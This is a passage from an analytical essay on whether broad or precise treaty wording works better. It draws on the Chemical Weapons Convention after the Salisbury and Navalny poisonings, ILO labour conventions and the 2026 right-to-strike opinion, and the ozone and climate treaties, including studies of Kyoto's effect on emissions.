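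But the Convention already had a ban broader than the one Canfil proposes. Article II, on the OPCW website, defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. Under this test, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, a water company may keep a tank of chlorine to purify water, but an army may not keep the same tank to fill shells.

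According to the annex that contains them, as published by the OPCW (2019), the lists "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, listed or not. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) applied this rule to novichok in *Updating the CWC*, which Canfil cites, and concluded that the Convention prohibited its use as a weapon even before the amendment.

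Governments accused Russia of a breach before the amendment. Kelle (2022) recounts in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that, within days of the attack, the UK told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated in chemical weapons use. The UK also accused Russia of failing for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. The UK and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. Russia called the accusations unfounded, and has consistently denied making novichok or taking part in the attack. If Russia had been relying on a gap in the treaty's list of chemicals, it would have had less need to deny the facts.

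Canfil also misreports some of those facts, writing that Skripal, his daughter and four other people died, and that everyone agreed Russia was responsible. Skripal and his daughter survived. Only Dawn Sturgess died, in July 2018, after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained a novichok.

Once these points are corrected, the two treaties look much more alike than Canfil suggests. Each contains a broad ban that covered a weapon its drafters had not named. The harder problems after Salisbury were proving who was responsible and responding. OPCW laboratories confirmed the British identification of the chemical, but the OPCW did not itself call it a nerve agent in the report. The UK raised the matter in the Executive Council without using the Convention's formal procedure for clarifying suspected breaches.

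### What the lists add

The lists make the Convention's inspection rules workable, because a factory manager could hardly follow those rules if they applied to every chemical that could hurt someone. After the amendment, a state that made the newly listed novichoks had to describe the facility to the OPCW, report its planned activities each year and accept inspections. Laboratories that made less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research or medicine were exempt.

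This combination of a broad ban and detailed lists resembles Braithwaite's proposal for tax law. Participants in Canfil's experiment read a definition that was either specific or partly general, so the experiment did not test a general ban with a separate list for inspectors.

New technology did outpace the list, which took time to correct. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of novichoks in October 2018. Russia made a rival proposal and then objected to the three countries' proposal. It eventually dropped one disputed group of chemicals, and the members adopted what remained of both proposals by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack on Skripal. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* quotes the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, as saying the change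 demonstrated the Convention's "adaptability".

The delay gave states time to dismantle facilities that they would have had to declare once the new entries took effect. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish its chemical weapons centre at Shikhany, where, according to former Soviet scientists, the novichok programme began. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that if the work finished before June 2020, Russia would not have to declare the site under the new rules.

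Secrecy helps to explain why novichok was missing from the original lists. The Soviet Union concealed the programme while diplomats negotiated the Convention. Western governments knew about it by the 1990s, but feared that naming the chemicals would expose their intelligence sources and show other countries what to make. A general ban does not require anyone to name the chemicals. Canfil adds that a government confident of keeping a technological lead may prefer narrow wording that will not cover its future inventions, and suggests that this could affect agreements on AI.

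### Broad and narrow entries on one list

Entries on an exact list can also be broad or narrow. The proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States defined each of two chemical families by a formula with variable parts. Kelle estimates that this covered about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting some of the variations. Russia's final proposal covered seven molecules in the same two families. Russia objected that the broader proposal might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity. The members accepted the broader version, but also adopted an entry from Russia's proposal that covered a single novichok compound containing a chemical group called guanidine.

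Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that this single entry left room for close relatives of the compound, and recommended listing the whole family. That August, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that was not on the amended list, although it combined features of several listed chemicals. According to a later article, summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it appeared to be a novichok containing guanidine. This is only one case, but it supports Canfil's point about general wording better than the contrast between the two treaties does. The gap affected the inspection rules and did not make the poisoning lawful.

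Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) attributes his death, with high likelihood, to epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. The Convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals includes only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The five governments did not wait for an amendment before informing the OPCW of a "Russian breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention", according to the part of the statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office (2026).

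Russia maintained that Navalny had died of natural causes, but this time it also disputed what the treaty covered. According to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*, Russia's representative to the OPCW argued that toxins should fall only under the separate treaty on biological weapons. This argument looks weak, because the Convention covers toxic chemicals of any origin and the OPCW's guidance puts toxins under both treaties. If the five governments are right about how Navalny died, the ban's breadth made it easier to accuse Russia but did not prevent the killing.

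## Labour conventions: who ratifies them and what follows

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has written treaties about working life since 1919. Some set an exact limit on working hours, and others state a right in a sentence or two. By May 2026 the ILO had adopted 192 conventions, 6 protocols and 209 recommendations, according to the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026). Conventions and protocols bind the members that ratify them, while recommendations only give guidance. IndustriALL's *ILO Platform Workers Convention 2026 Explained* (2026) introduces a newer convention, for people who work through digital platforms.

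### How the ILO adopts and supervises conventions

Each of the ILO's 187 member states sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual International Labour Conference. Delegates vote individually, so a country's employer delegate can vote against a convention that its government supports. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority. Boockmann, in *Decision-Making on ILO Conventions and Recommendations*, found that many votes came close to consensus, but that texts on working conditions met sizeable opposition, mostly from employers. Boockmann also notes that recommendations, which are not binding, often contain more detailed provisions than conventions.

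In 1919 some governments wanted a stronger rule than voluntary ratification. Italy proposed that conventions should bind every member automatically, with a right of appeal to the League of Nations. Britain proposed automatic ratification after a year unless the national legislature rejected the text. Other governments found both proposals too intrusive (Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi 2011, *Why do states commit to international labour standards?*). Members accepted only a duty to put each new convention before the competent national authority, usually parliament, within a year. This puts the convention on the political agenda, but parliament can reject it or do nothing.

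Countries that ratify must report regularly on how they apply the convention. The Committee of Experts, 20 specialists who serve as individuals, checks these reports against information from trade unions and employers. It sends a "direct request" when it has a technical question and publishes an "observation" when it finds a serious problem. A committee of government, employer and worker delegates then picks some observations to discuss at the conference. Boockmann found that most observations were repeats, which suggests governments often took years to respond.

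Unions and employers can also complain directly about a government. Most complaints about union rights go to the Committee on Freedom of Association, set up in 1951. A complaint by another member state can lead to a commission of inquiry. If the government ignores the commission's findings, the Governing Body, the ILO's executive, can recommend further action under Article 33 of the ILO's constitution, including sanctions by other members. Menashe (2026), in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters*, counts three uses of this power in more than a century, against Myanmar in 2000, Belarus in 2023 and Myanmar again in 2025. ILO members have thus delegated a good deal of monitoring and interpretation, but very little power to punish.

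### Exact limits, broad rights and statements of principle

The table arranges five ILO instruments roughly from the most exact to the broadest.

| Instrument | What it asks for | Type of wording | How it reaches a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919 (No. 1) | An 8-hour day and a 48-hour week | Numerical limits | Ratification |
| Maritime Labour Convention, 2006 | Decent hours, cabins, food and medical care for seafarers | Exact mandatory standards with advisory guidelines | Ratification |
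| Promotional framework on occupational safety and health, 2006 (No. 187) | A national policy, system and programme for safety at work | Clear steps, no fixed results | Ratification |
| Freedom of Association Convention, 1948 (No. 87) | Freedom for workers and employers to form organisations and run them | General rights | Ratification |
| Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work, 1998 | Respect for a few basic principles | Short statements of principle | Membership alone |

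Some provisions of the Maritime Labour Convention are precise but not binding. Part A of the convention's code is mandatory and Part B is advisory, although governments must give Part B due consideration. Under Part A, a country must either limit seafarers' work to 14 hours in any 24 or guarantee them a minimum period of rest. Part B advises a limit of eight hours a day for seafarers under 18. This advice is as exact as the mandatory rule, so anyone can tell whether a country follows it, but a country that doesn't follow it has not broken the convention.

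Convention No. 187 requires specific procedures but not specific results. An outsider can check whether a government has written a national safety programme and consulted unions and employers about it. But the convention sets no limit on the number of accidents or the amount of dust a worker may breathe, so a government could comply fully while its factories stayed dangerous.

Broad rights seem to attract more ratifications than detailed rules, but breadth does not guarantee that a country will ratify. Novitz and Hendy (2026), in *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*, give 158 ratifications for Convention No. 87, and Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law* gives 157. Only five countries ratified the Hours of Work Convention in its first three years. The United States and Brazil have not ratified No. 87, although its main rights fit into a few sentences.

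Conventions also differ in subject and in how much the ILO promotes them. Blanpain, Bisom-Rapp and colleagues (2012), in *The International Labour Organization and International Labor Standards*, describe how the ILO's head decided in 1994 to concentrate on seven basic conventions, including No. 87. The organisation has since promoted these much harder than its technical conventions. The Worst Forms of Child Labour Convention of 1999 joined the group and soon had more than 180 ratifications, but hardly any government would want to defend child trafficking, however the treaty was worded. A limit on working hours, such as the one in No. 1, raises costs for ordinary employers, and a government may worry that foreign competitors will ignore it. No. 1 and No. 87 therefore differ in subject, period and level of promotion as well as in drafting style.

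### Who ratifies

Most members ratify only a fraction of the conventions the ILO adopts. By July 1999 there were 182 conventions and 174 members, and Boockmann counted 6,604 ratifications, an average of 38 per member or about 21 per cent of the possible total. He also estimated that a member had about a 25 per cent chance of ratifying a convention within 25 years of its adoption. That chance varied greatly between industrialised and developing countries and between subjects. Countries quite often ratified conventions that were decades old, so a count taken after five years is a poor guide to eventual membership. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject or the country can reasonably start with the estimate of 25 per cent over 25 years.

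Some causes of ratification are domestic. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi expect a country to be more likely to ratify when the governing parties share the convention's values, unions are strong, the changes are affordable and the constitution makes ratification easy. They expect the same when the country already does what the convention requires, which is the plainest form of the selection effect. They credit several earlier studies, including Boockmann's from 2001, with testing such explanations and identifying which ones matter.

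Whether a country ratifies can also depend on what other countries do, as the early history of the Hours of Work Convention shows. India, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Romania and Bulgaria ratified quickly, though India's obligations were lighter than most countries' because the convention allowed British India a 60-hour week. Progress then stalled because the industrial powers were waiting for each other. In a House of Commons debate in April 1925, Thomas Shaw, a former Labour minister, said that France would ratify as soon as Germany did, and that Belgium was willing if it could be sure that Britain, France and Germany would ratify too. Guy Kindersley, a Conservative, complained that when one country ratified and its competitor did not, the convention widened the gap it was supposed to close.

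Socialist parties governed in Britain, Germany, Denmark, Norway and Sweden during these years, but none of those countries ratified, so the parties in power do not explain the delay. In Britain, employers and a powerful railway union opposed the convention. The head of the international union federation complained that many millions of workers were going without the eight-hour rule because two million British workers did not want it. This opposition is consistent with Goldstein and Martin's argument that exact terms help opponents organise, since an eight-hour limit lets each industry work out what it would have to change.

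The later and larger test is statistical. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi (2014), in *Why do states commit to international labor standards?*, studied seven core conventions and 187 countries from 1948 to 2009. They used spatial regression, a method that treats what other countries have done as a possible cause of what each country does next. The "distance" between two countries can be anything that might carry influence, such as how directly they compete for the same export markets. In simplified form:

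Chance of ratifying = country's own circumstances + a × (share of trade rivals that have ratified) + b × (share of peers that have ratified)

*a* should be positive if governments fear that rivals will undercut them, because each rival's ratification makes it safer to follow, and *b* should be positive if governments want to behave as respectable peers do. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi found strong evidence for both. In a 2010 draft covering 40 years, they had found more support for the influence of peers than for that of rivals, so we can be more confident that both effects exist than about their relative size.

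Similar countries may also ratify together because they face the same outside pressure. The ILO's promotion of its core conventions in the 1990s may have had this effect, as may a trading partner that makes the same demand of several exporters. In a spatial model, such shared pressure can look like influence between neighbours unless it is included as a separate cause.

The study's result on rivals has implications for wording, although the study did not compare exact conventions with broad ones. A government that would limit working hours only if its competitors did the same needs a promise it can check. A limit of 48 hours might reassure a British mill owner about German mills in a way that a duty to keep hours "reasonable" would not. But an exact limit also puts the first country to ratify at a greater disadvantage. On subjects that affect competition, negotiators may therefore need exact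 terms and a way for the main rivals to accept them together, such as a rule that the treaty takes effect only once certain countries have ratified.

### What happens after ratification

Studies disagree even about the direction of ratification's effects. Ma (2024), in *Reporting Compliance*, cites David Strang and Patricia Chang's 1993 work on welfare spending and Dani Rodrik's 1996 study for the finding that welfare provision and wages often rose after countries ratified. Ma places Boockmann's 2010 study of child labour among works that doubt whether the ILO has the means to protect workers. The favourable results may reflect selection, since a country that is growing richer might have spent more on welfare anyway.

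In *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights*, Peksen and Blanton (2017) examined seven fundamental conventions between 1981 and 2011 and found that countries that had ratified them tended to respect workers' rights less. They suggest that ratification may undercut the rights it recognises. Samwer's explanation, in *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards*, is that governments ratify to win a better reputation and better trade terms abroad, and then neglect the standards at home. Samwer gives the example of Qatar, which had accepted five of the eight fundamental conventions when it won the right to host the football World Cup, yet migrant workers there depended on a sponsoring employer for their visas.

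Peksen and Blanton did try to deal with selection. According to Samwer, they jointly estimated one equation for ratification and another for workers' rights. Like von Stein's model of the monetary fund's members, this relies on assumptions about hidden causes. For example, a government that starts jailing union leaders might ratify a convention to quieten protests from its trading partners. Ratification would then be associated with poor treatment of workers in the data, although the poor treatment began first.

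Supervision can also make a country look worse by revealing more. Suppose a government commits 100 violations a year and outsiders learn of 40. After it ratifies a convention, the Committee of Experts starts asking questions and unions start sending evidence. If violations fall to 80 but outsiders learn of 60, the recorded number rises by half while the true number falls by a fifth. Fariss found this kind of error in ratings of torture. It could affect ratings of labour rights at least as much, because the ILO's procedures exist to collect complaints.

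These objections do not show that the conventions work. Samwer measured labour law and practice in 132 countries over the same three decades and also found that ratification had a limited and partly adverse effect overall. The exception was countries in transition, where ratification could have a positive effect. This matches Simmons's finding that human rights treaties had their clearest effects in such countries.

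None of these studies isolates the effect of precision. The seven fundamental conventions are mostly statements of rights, and the researchers analysed them as a group or compared them across countries. A finding that ratification achieves little is therefore evidence about broad, weakly enforced labour rights, not evidence that a numerical limit on hours would have done better.

### Changes in law and changes in practice

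Ma's study is more informative because it compares two ways of supervising labour rights within the ILO. In routine review, the Committee of Experts and the conference examine governments' regular reports. The complaints procedure, run by the Committee on Freedom of Association, relies on unions and other outsiders to report violations. Both cover collective labour rights and belong to the same organisation, so differences in the ILO's budget, members or general authority cannot easily explain a difference in results.

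Ma collected ratification records for 177 member states from 1985 to 2012, along with more than 3,000 complaints and 8,000 reports. The main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in countries that become subject to a procedure with the change over the same years in countries that do not. If a rights score rose from 40 to 50 in the first group and from 40 to 46 in the second, the procedure's estimated effect would be four points, the difference between the two increases.

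Routine review improved only laws and policies, which Ma calls institutions. The complaints procedure improved both laws and conduct, such as how governments treated unions and activists. The likely reason is that a committee in Geneva can read in a labour code that public employees are banned from joining a union, but it won't know that the police broke up a meeting unless somebody who was there reports it. In Ma's case studies of Cambodia and China, preparing the reports drew the government into a continuing exchange with the ILO.

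Ma's result may overstate the effect of complaints. Unions complain when conditions are unusually bad, and unusually bad years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whether or not a committee gets involved. Complaints also require unions or foreign allies able to make them, and those groups may be pressing the government in other ways. Still, earlier work by Faradj Koliev and co-authors also linked ILO reporting and public criticism to greater respect for labour rights.

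Evidence from the Americas shows a similar gap between law and practice. In *The Internationalization of Sources of Labor Law*, Brudney (2017) traced the influence of ILO standards on child labour and union rights in more than twenty countries since about 1990. Brudney, who is a member of the ILO's Committee of Experts but wrote in a personal capacity, found that legislation, court rulings and government policy had changed substantially, but workplaces had changed less. Some of the pressure came from the ILO's supervision and some from trade agreements that incorporated its standards. Brudney suggests that a government worried about its exports may keep a new labour law but send out fewer inspectors, because repealing the law would attract more attention.

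The advantage of detailed wording over broad wording is mostly in legislation, where a committee can compare the national law with the convention. Detailed wording does less to change practice unless someone on the spot can report what happens. A state can easily copy the eight-hour rule into its labour code, for example, but an inspector still has to check how long people work.

### Did principles displace standards?

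By the 1990s critics inside and outside the ILO complained that members were ignoring its newer conventions and that many of the old ones were obsolete. The organisation responded in 1998 with a short declaration that all members, even those that have not ratified the relevant conventions, have an obligation "arising from the very fact of membership" to respect four principles: freedom of association and collective bargaining, and the elimination of forced labour, child labour and discrimination at work. Governments added a fifth, a safe and healthy working environment, in 2022. The follow-up to the declaration is promotional, consisting of reports and technical help rather than complaints and findings of breach.

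The legal scholar Philip Alston attacked this change in 2004, arguing that general principles had displaced standards whose content the ILO had worked out over decades. According to Menashe, he worried particularly that people running regulatory schemes outside the ILO could adopt a phrase such as "freedom of association" and decide for themselves what it required. He wanted to anchor the principles in the conventions. In an article that year, Alston and James Heenan warned that the declaration could shrink the international labour code, since its short list of core rights leaves out wages, hours and much else.

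Brian Langille replied in 2005 that Alston was lamenting the loss of enforcement that had never existed. "The ILO has never 'enforced' anything", Langille wrote, and its supervision works by persuasion and, at most, public shaming. If he was right, workers lost no real enforcement when the ILO moved from conventions to principles. Francis Maupain, a former legal adviser to the ILO, also defended the declaration, as a way to revitalise the system rather than retreat from it.

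Langille and Alston were partly arguing about different things. Langille is right that the ILO almost never punishes anybody, but a convention can have definite content without penalties, and a union lawyer can use that content in a national court or a trade dispute. The declaration's text also gives some support to Alston's opponents, because it refers to the rights "which are the subject of those Conventions". A reader who wants to know what freedom of association means can follow that reference to Convention No. 87 and the decisions made under it.

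Samwer tested the new approach by asking whether ratification did more for labour standards after 1998 than before. Overall it did not, and the association between ratification and standards was slightly more negative. This is evidence, though not decisive, that promoting a few principles did not make conventions work better. The countries that ratified late may have been those that liked the conventions least, and the 1998 change reached every member at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Growing numbers of members ratified the core conventions, which is evidence against the idea that principles simply replaced them.

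The warning about a shrinking labour code is harder to dismiss. It resembles Linos and Pegram's suspicion that governments shift their effort to whatever an international text marks as important. Unsafe work kills and injures many people, yet the ILO took 24 years to add safety to its list of fundamental principles. The list still omits hours and wages, the subjects of some of the ILO's most exact conventions.

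### The right to strike

The general wording of the ILO's Convention No. 87 left the right to strike in dispute for decades. The convention never mentions strikes, but Article 3 gives workers' and employers' organisations the right "to organise their administration and activities and to formulate their programmes". Governments, unions and employers disagreed about whether those activities include refusing to work.

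In 1959 the ILO's Committee of Experts saw only "a possibility" that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention, but by 1992 it held that Article 3 covers recourse to strikes. Employers' representatives had begun to contest this reading in 1989, and they also denied that the committee had authority to interpret conventions. In 2012 the dispute kept employers and workers from agreeing on which cases to examine, so the conference committee examined no cases of non-compliance that year, on any subject. Since then it has avoided the right to strike in its conclusions.

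In November 2023 the Governing Body, which has 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers, asked the International Court of Justice to decide. CEBRI's *The Right to Strike* gives the vote as 33 to 21, with two abstentions. The International Labour Organization (2023) told the court that on the following day the Governing Body declined to put a new standard on the right to strike on the next conference's agenda. Its members thus chose to ask judges what a broad text meant rather than ask negotiators to write a more exact one.

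On 21 May 2026 the court held, by ten votes to four, that the convention protects the right to strike. It began with the ordinary meaning of "activity", which is any action taken to pursue an objective. The convention defines a workers' organisation as one that exists to further and defend workers' interests, and a strike is one of the main things such organisations do for that purpose. The convention allows countries to exclude the armed forces and the police, and requires everyone to respect the law of the land, but it does not mention strikes, and the court saw no reason to treat that silence as an exclusion.

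In practice, most parties had accepted the reading of the ILO's supervisory bodies, but several had objected, so the court could not find that the parties agreed. It relied instead on other treaties, including the UN covenant on economic and social rights, which expressly protects the right to strike and which all but eight parties to Convention No. 87 have joined. The court also said it could give "great weight" to the supervisory bodies but remained free to disagree with them.

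The best evidence that the convention does not protect the right to strike is its drafting history. In 1948 the ILO's secretariat noted that several governments thought the proposed convention was about freedom of association "and not to the right to strike". The secretariat agreed and left the subject out. The court answered that the discussion had mostly concerned strikes by public officials, and that the drafters had left the general question open. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome but thinks the court needed stronger reasoning to show that states had consented to it. Novitz and Hendy are surprised only that the vote was not unanimous.

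General wording succeeded here in a different way than in Canfil's experiment. The satellite in the experiment was a new invention, but strikes were familiar in 1948, and an American union federation had proposed asking about the right to strike when the drafting began. The broad word "activities" let negotiators adopt the convention without settling an issue they already knew about, and a court settled it 78 years later. Between rival states with no agreed court, the argument of 1989 might have continued.

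The opinion also does not bind governments, and it leaves most of the practical detail open. The court stated that it had not determined the right's "precise content, scope or conditions", so a government can still argue that nurses may not strike, or that a union must give a month's notice and win a ballot first. The Committee on Freedom of Association has decided many such questions, and its decisions now carry more authority. It is too early to judge whether any country has changed its strike law because of the opinion.

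### Enforcement by outsiders

The ILO itself rarely imposes penalties, but others sometimes do so using its standards. Menashe finds that multinational companies increasingly rely on these standards in their codes of conduct, as do intergovernmental bodies, states in their trade and supply-chain rules, and national and regional courts. Many of these are not bound by the conventions they cite. Companies cannot ratify conventions, and a state may apply a standard to imports from a country that never accepted it.

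The outsiders control access to markets, which the ILO does not. Under the Better Factories Cambodia programme, for example, garment factories that met labour standards to a certain extent could gain better access to buyers. Menashe argues that ILO standards are popular because firms and governments want to know that their competitors follow the same rules. A widely accepted benchmark is useful for that even where it has no legal force. The 1925 House of Commons debate raised the same worry, though there the other party was a treaty partner rather than a buyer or an importing state.

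Outside enforcement brings back Alston's problem, because each enforcer can interpret the standard differently. Private codes vary in how closely they follow ILO law, and companies choose standards partly for marketing. Desirée LeClercq, another legal scholar, makes the same complaint about states. The Maritime Labour Convention leaves much of its enforcement to national authorities, and she argues that when organisations delegate in this way, states interpret international rules according to their own laws and priorities. Exact wording limits that freedom. A port inspector can measure a cabin or check recorded hours against a number, but an importer that promises to respect freedom of association has to decide what the phrase means.

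Menashe's evidence is stronger on how often outsiders use ILO standards than on how that use affects workers. A code of conduct can cite Convention No. 87 while the supplier's managers dismiss anyone who joins a union. Courts come closest to making the standards protect workers, since their judgments bind governments, but they do not always follow the ILO. The European Court of Human Rights has drawn on Convention No. 87 and the ILO's interpretation of it in several cases about unions. In 2023 it considered both in a case brought by German teachers with civil-servant status whom the authorities had disciplined for striking, and it upheld the ban on strikes by civil servants.

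## Treaties that begin with principles and add detail later

Governments left the question of a right to strike unresolved in 1948, and judges settled it 78 years later. Negotiators can also plan to fill such gaps themselves, by first adopting a framework convention that sets general aims and procedures and then using those procedures to agree on the details.

The convention contains an aim, some general duties such as research and reporting, and rules for adding to the text. It also creates a conference of the parties, a meeting of all the members usually held every year or two. The conference can negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties that each state must ratify, or adopt decisions and guidelines, which need no ratification but usually have no binding force. Some treaties also have a quicker procedure for technical annexes, so members can change a number or a list without ratifying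 a new treaty.

Adding detail through a protocol takes much longer than adding it through a decision. Under the UN climate convention, a protocol must be proposed six months before the meeting that adopts it, as Bodansky explains in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, and ratification can then take years. A decision takes one meeting. When companies began to sell devices that heat tobacco without burning it, the conference of the tobacco convention decided that these "are tobacco products" and so covered by the treaty, according to McHardy (2021) in *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. A standing conference can thus extend an old treaty to a new invention, whereas in Canfil's experiment, whether the treaty applied depended on how lawyers read its wording.

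### Ozone: a timetable with help

Members of the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, from March 1985, promised to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures", but they did not have to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 added a timetable for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Industrialised members had to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level, cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and halve it from 1998. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In 1990 the members agreed to end consumption by 2000 and set up a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs. Two years later they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

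Members could tighten the timetable this quickly because changes to the schedule for a chemical already on the list bind every member without ratification. If members cannot reach consensus, a large majority can adopt such a change. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, a review of 147 articles, Kalfagianni and Young (2022) note that researchers have compared these procedures with the periodic stocktake in the Paris Agreement on climate change.

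Members have since ended almost all production of CFCs, but the exact timetable was not the only cause. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. The trade restrictions penalised countries that stayed outside the protocol, and the fund gave poorer countries a reason to join, in line with Bernauer and colleagues' results on aid. Public alarm also grew after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention. A comparison of the years before and after 1987 therefore cannot separate the effect of the timetable from the effect of that alarm.

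Detail probably mattered partly because the other measures depended on it. Customs officers cannot restrict trade in a chemical unless someone has listed it, and a fund cannot work out a country's extra costs without knowing what the country must phase out and when. Companies could also use a firm date to see when their customers would need substitutes.

Climate negotiators later set binding numerical targets in the Kyoto Protocol, although coal and oil had no cheap substitute in 1997 and the treaty did not restrict trade with outsiders. *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2015) cites two critics, Prins and Rayner, who complained that Kyoto borrowed its design from treaties on CFCs, sulphur and nuclear weapons. If exact targets were enough by themselves, Kyoto should have had a large and obvious effect.

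### Climate: binding targets, then self-chosen ones

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of May 1992 set only a non-binding emissions target for industrialised countries. Its first conference opened talks on a protocol in 1995, and a year later most governments called for binding targets. In the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, 37 industrialised countries accepted individual limits that added up to an average cut of 5.2 per cent from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012.

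The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew its support in 2001, the others could reach that share only with Russia, which ratified in November 2004. The protocol took effect in February 2005, when, according to Bodansky, its targets covered about a quarter of world emissions. A second round of targets, the Doha Amendment, applied from 2013 to 2020 but did not enter into force until the last day of 2020.

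After governments failed to agree on a wider treaty at Copenhagen in 2009, the Paris Agreement of December 2015 combined exact procedures with targets that each government chooses for itself. Every member must submit a plan, submit a new one every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to reach its target. C2ES's *Reinvigorating the UN Climate Regime in the Wider Landscape of Climate Action* (2023) describes these requirements as obligations of conduct rather than result, based on the reasoning that governments will do more once others can compare their efforts.

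ENSURED (2025), a European research project, points out that the Paris Agreement took effect less than a year after its adoption and gained almost universal membership. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to take effect. Governments still cared about the wording of the Paris Agreement. Bodansky recounts that the last issue in Paris was a drafting error that had put "shall" where negotiators intended "should", which would have turned a recommendation into a duty.

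Members of the Paris Agreement have kept adding detail, but mostly about procedures and money. They completed the rulebook for reporting and carbon trading in 2021. Erbach and Jensen (2025), in *The Paris Agreement 10 years on*, list a fund for climate damage in 2022, a new finance goal in 2024 and indicators for adapting to climate change in 2025. Each government still chooses its own emission targets, so a framework does not always move towards more exact duties.

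### Did Kyoto's targets lower emissions?

The UN climate secretariat reported that emissions from the 37 largest polluters under the Kyoto Protocol fell by 22 per cent, according to *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari, 2026). The countries measured their cuts from 1990, just before industry collapsed across the former Soviet bloc, so to judge the protocol's effect, researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without it.

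Several studies of the Kyoto Protocol found a modest fall in emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, estimated that binding commitments reduced domestic carbon dioxide emissions by about 7 per cent. Because countries chose whether to accept these commitments, they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would do so. Joining the court does not directly affect emissions, but it indicates a general willingness to accept treaties. However, governments that favour treaties may also favour environmental regulation, which weakens this method.

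Aichele and Felbermayr also found no fall in these countries' carbon footprints, which count the emissions from making everything a country consumes, including imports. In an earlier version of the study, emissions from imports rose by 17 percentage points relative to domestic emissions. Some production and its emissions had apparently moved to countries without targets.

Almer and Winkler argued that the estimates of 7 to 10 per cent were spurious. Emissions in countries without targets were already growing faster before Kyoto, so those countries were a poor guide to what would have happened in Europe or Japan. Almer and Winkler used the synthetic control method, which builds a separate comparison for each country:

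Effect in a given year = country's actual emissions − weighted average of emissions in regions without targets

The researchers choose the weights, for example 60 per cent for one region and 40 per cent for another, so that the average matches the country as closely as possible in the years before the treaty. Almer and Winkler examined 15 Western countries and got the best matches from American states, which are rich and never had a Kyoto target. They found no significant, lasting effect in any of the 15, whether they counted from 1997, from ratification or from the protocol's entry into force. The method could detect large shocks, since it picked up the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), reports "very little evidence" of a reduction.

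Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method but estimated one effect for all the industrialised members together, and found emissions about 7 per cent lower than expected. The two results may be compatible. If the estimate for each country were off by about 10 per cent in either direction, a true fall of 7 per cent would be hard to see in any single country. The average error across 25 countries would be only about 2 per cent if the errors were independent. But averaging does not remove an error that all the countries share, such as one from a comparison group whose emissions were going to grow faster anyway.

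The newest estimate, from Nguyen and colleagues, is a fall of about 9 per cent after ratification, with no clear effect from the Doha Amendment. This is weak evidence about exact targets, because the study treats countries with and without targets alike. It counts China, which had no target, as affected from 2002, just like New Zealand, which had one. Nguyen and colleagues also state that every country ratified, although the United States never did. The fall also appears within three years of ratification, which for a country that ratified in 2002 is before the limits applied.

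Kyoto may have lowered emissions in the countries with targets by several per cent, but the evidence does not rule out an effect close to zero. The effect on the world total must have been small, because a 7 per cent cut by countries that produce a quarter of world emissions reduces the total by less than 2 per cent, even if no production moves elsewhere.

### Has Paris changed national policy?

Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement quickly, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead asked officials and outside experts to imagine the world without the agreement. The OECD's *The added value of the Paris Agreement* scores their answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The table shows the average scores for 2024.

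| Statement | With Paris | Imagined without Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Officials: climate is a priority in my country | 84 | 51 |
| Officials: my country's climate policies are stringent | 70 | 41 |
| Experts: climate is an international priority | 65 | 45 |
| Experts: the world's climate policies are stringent | 52 | 32 |

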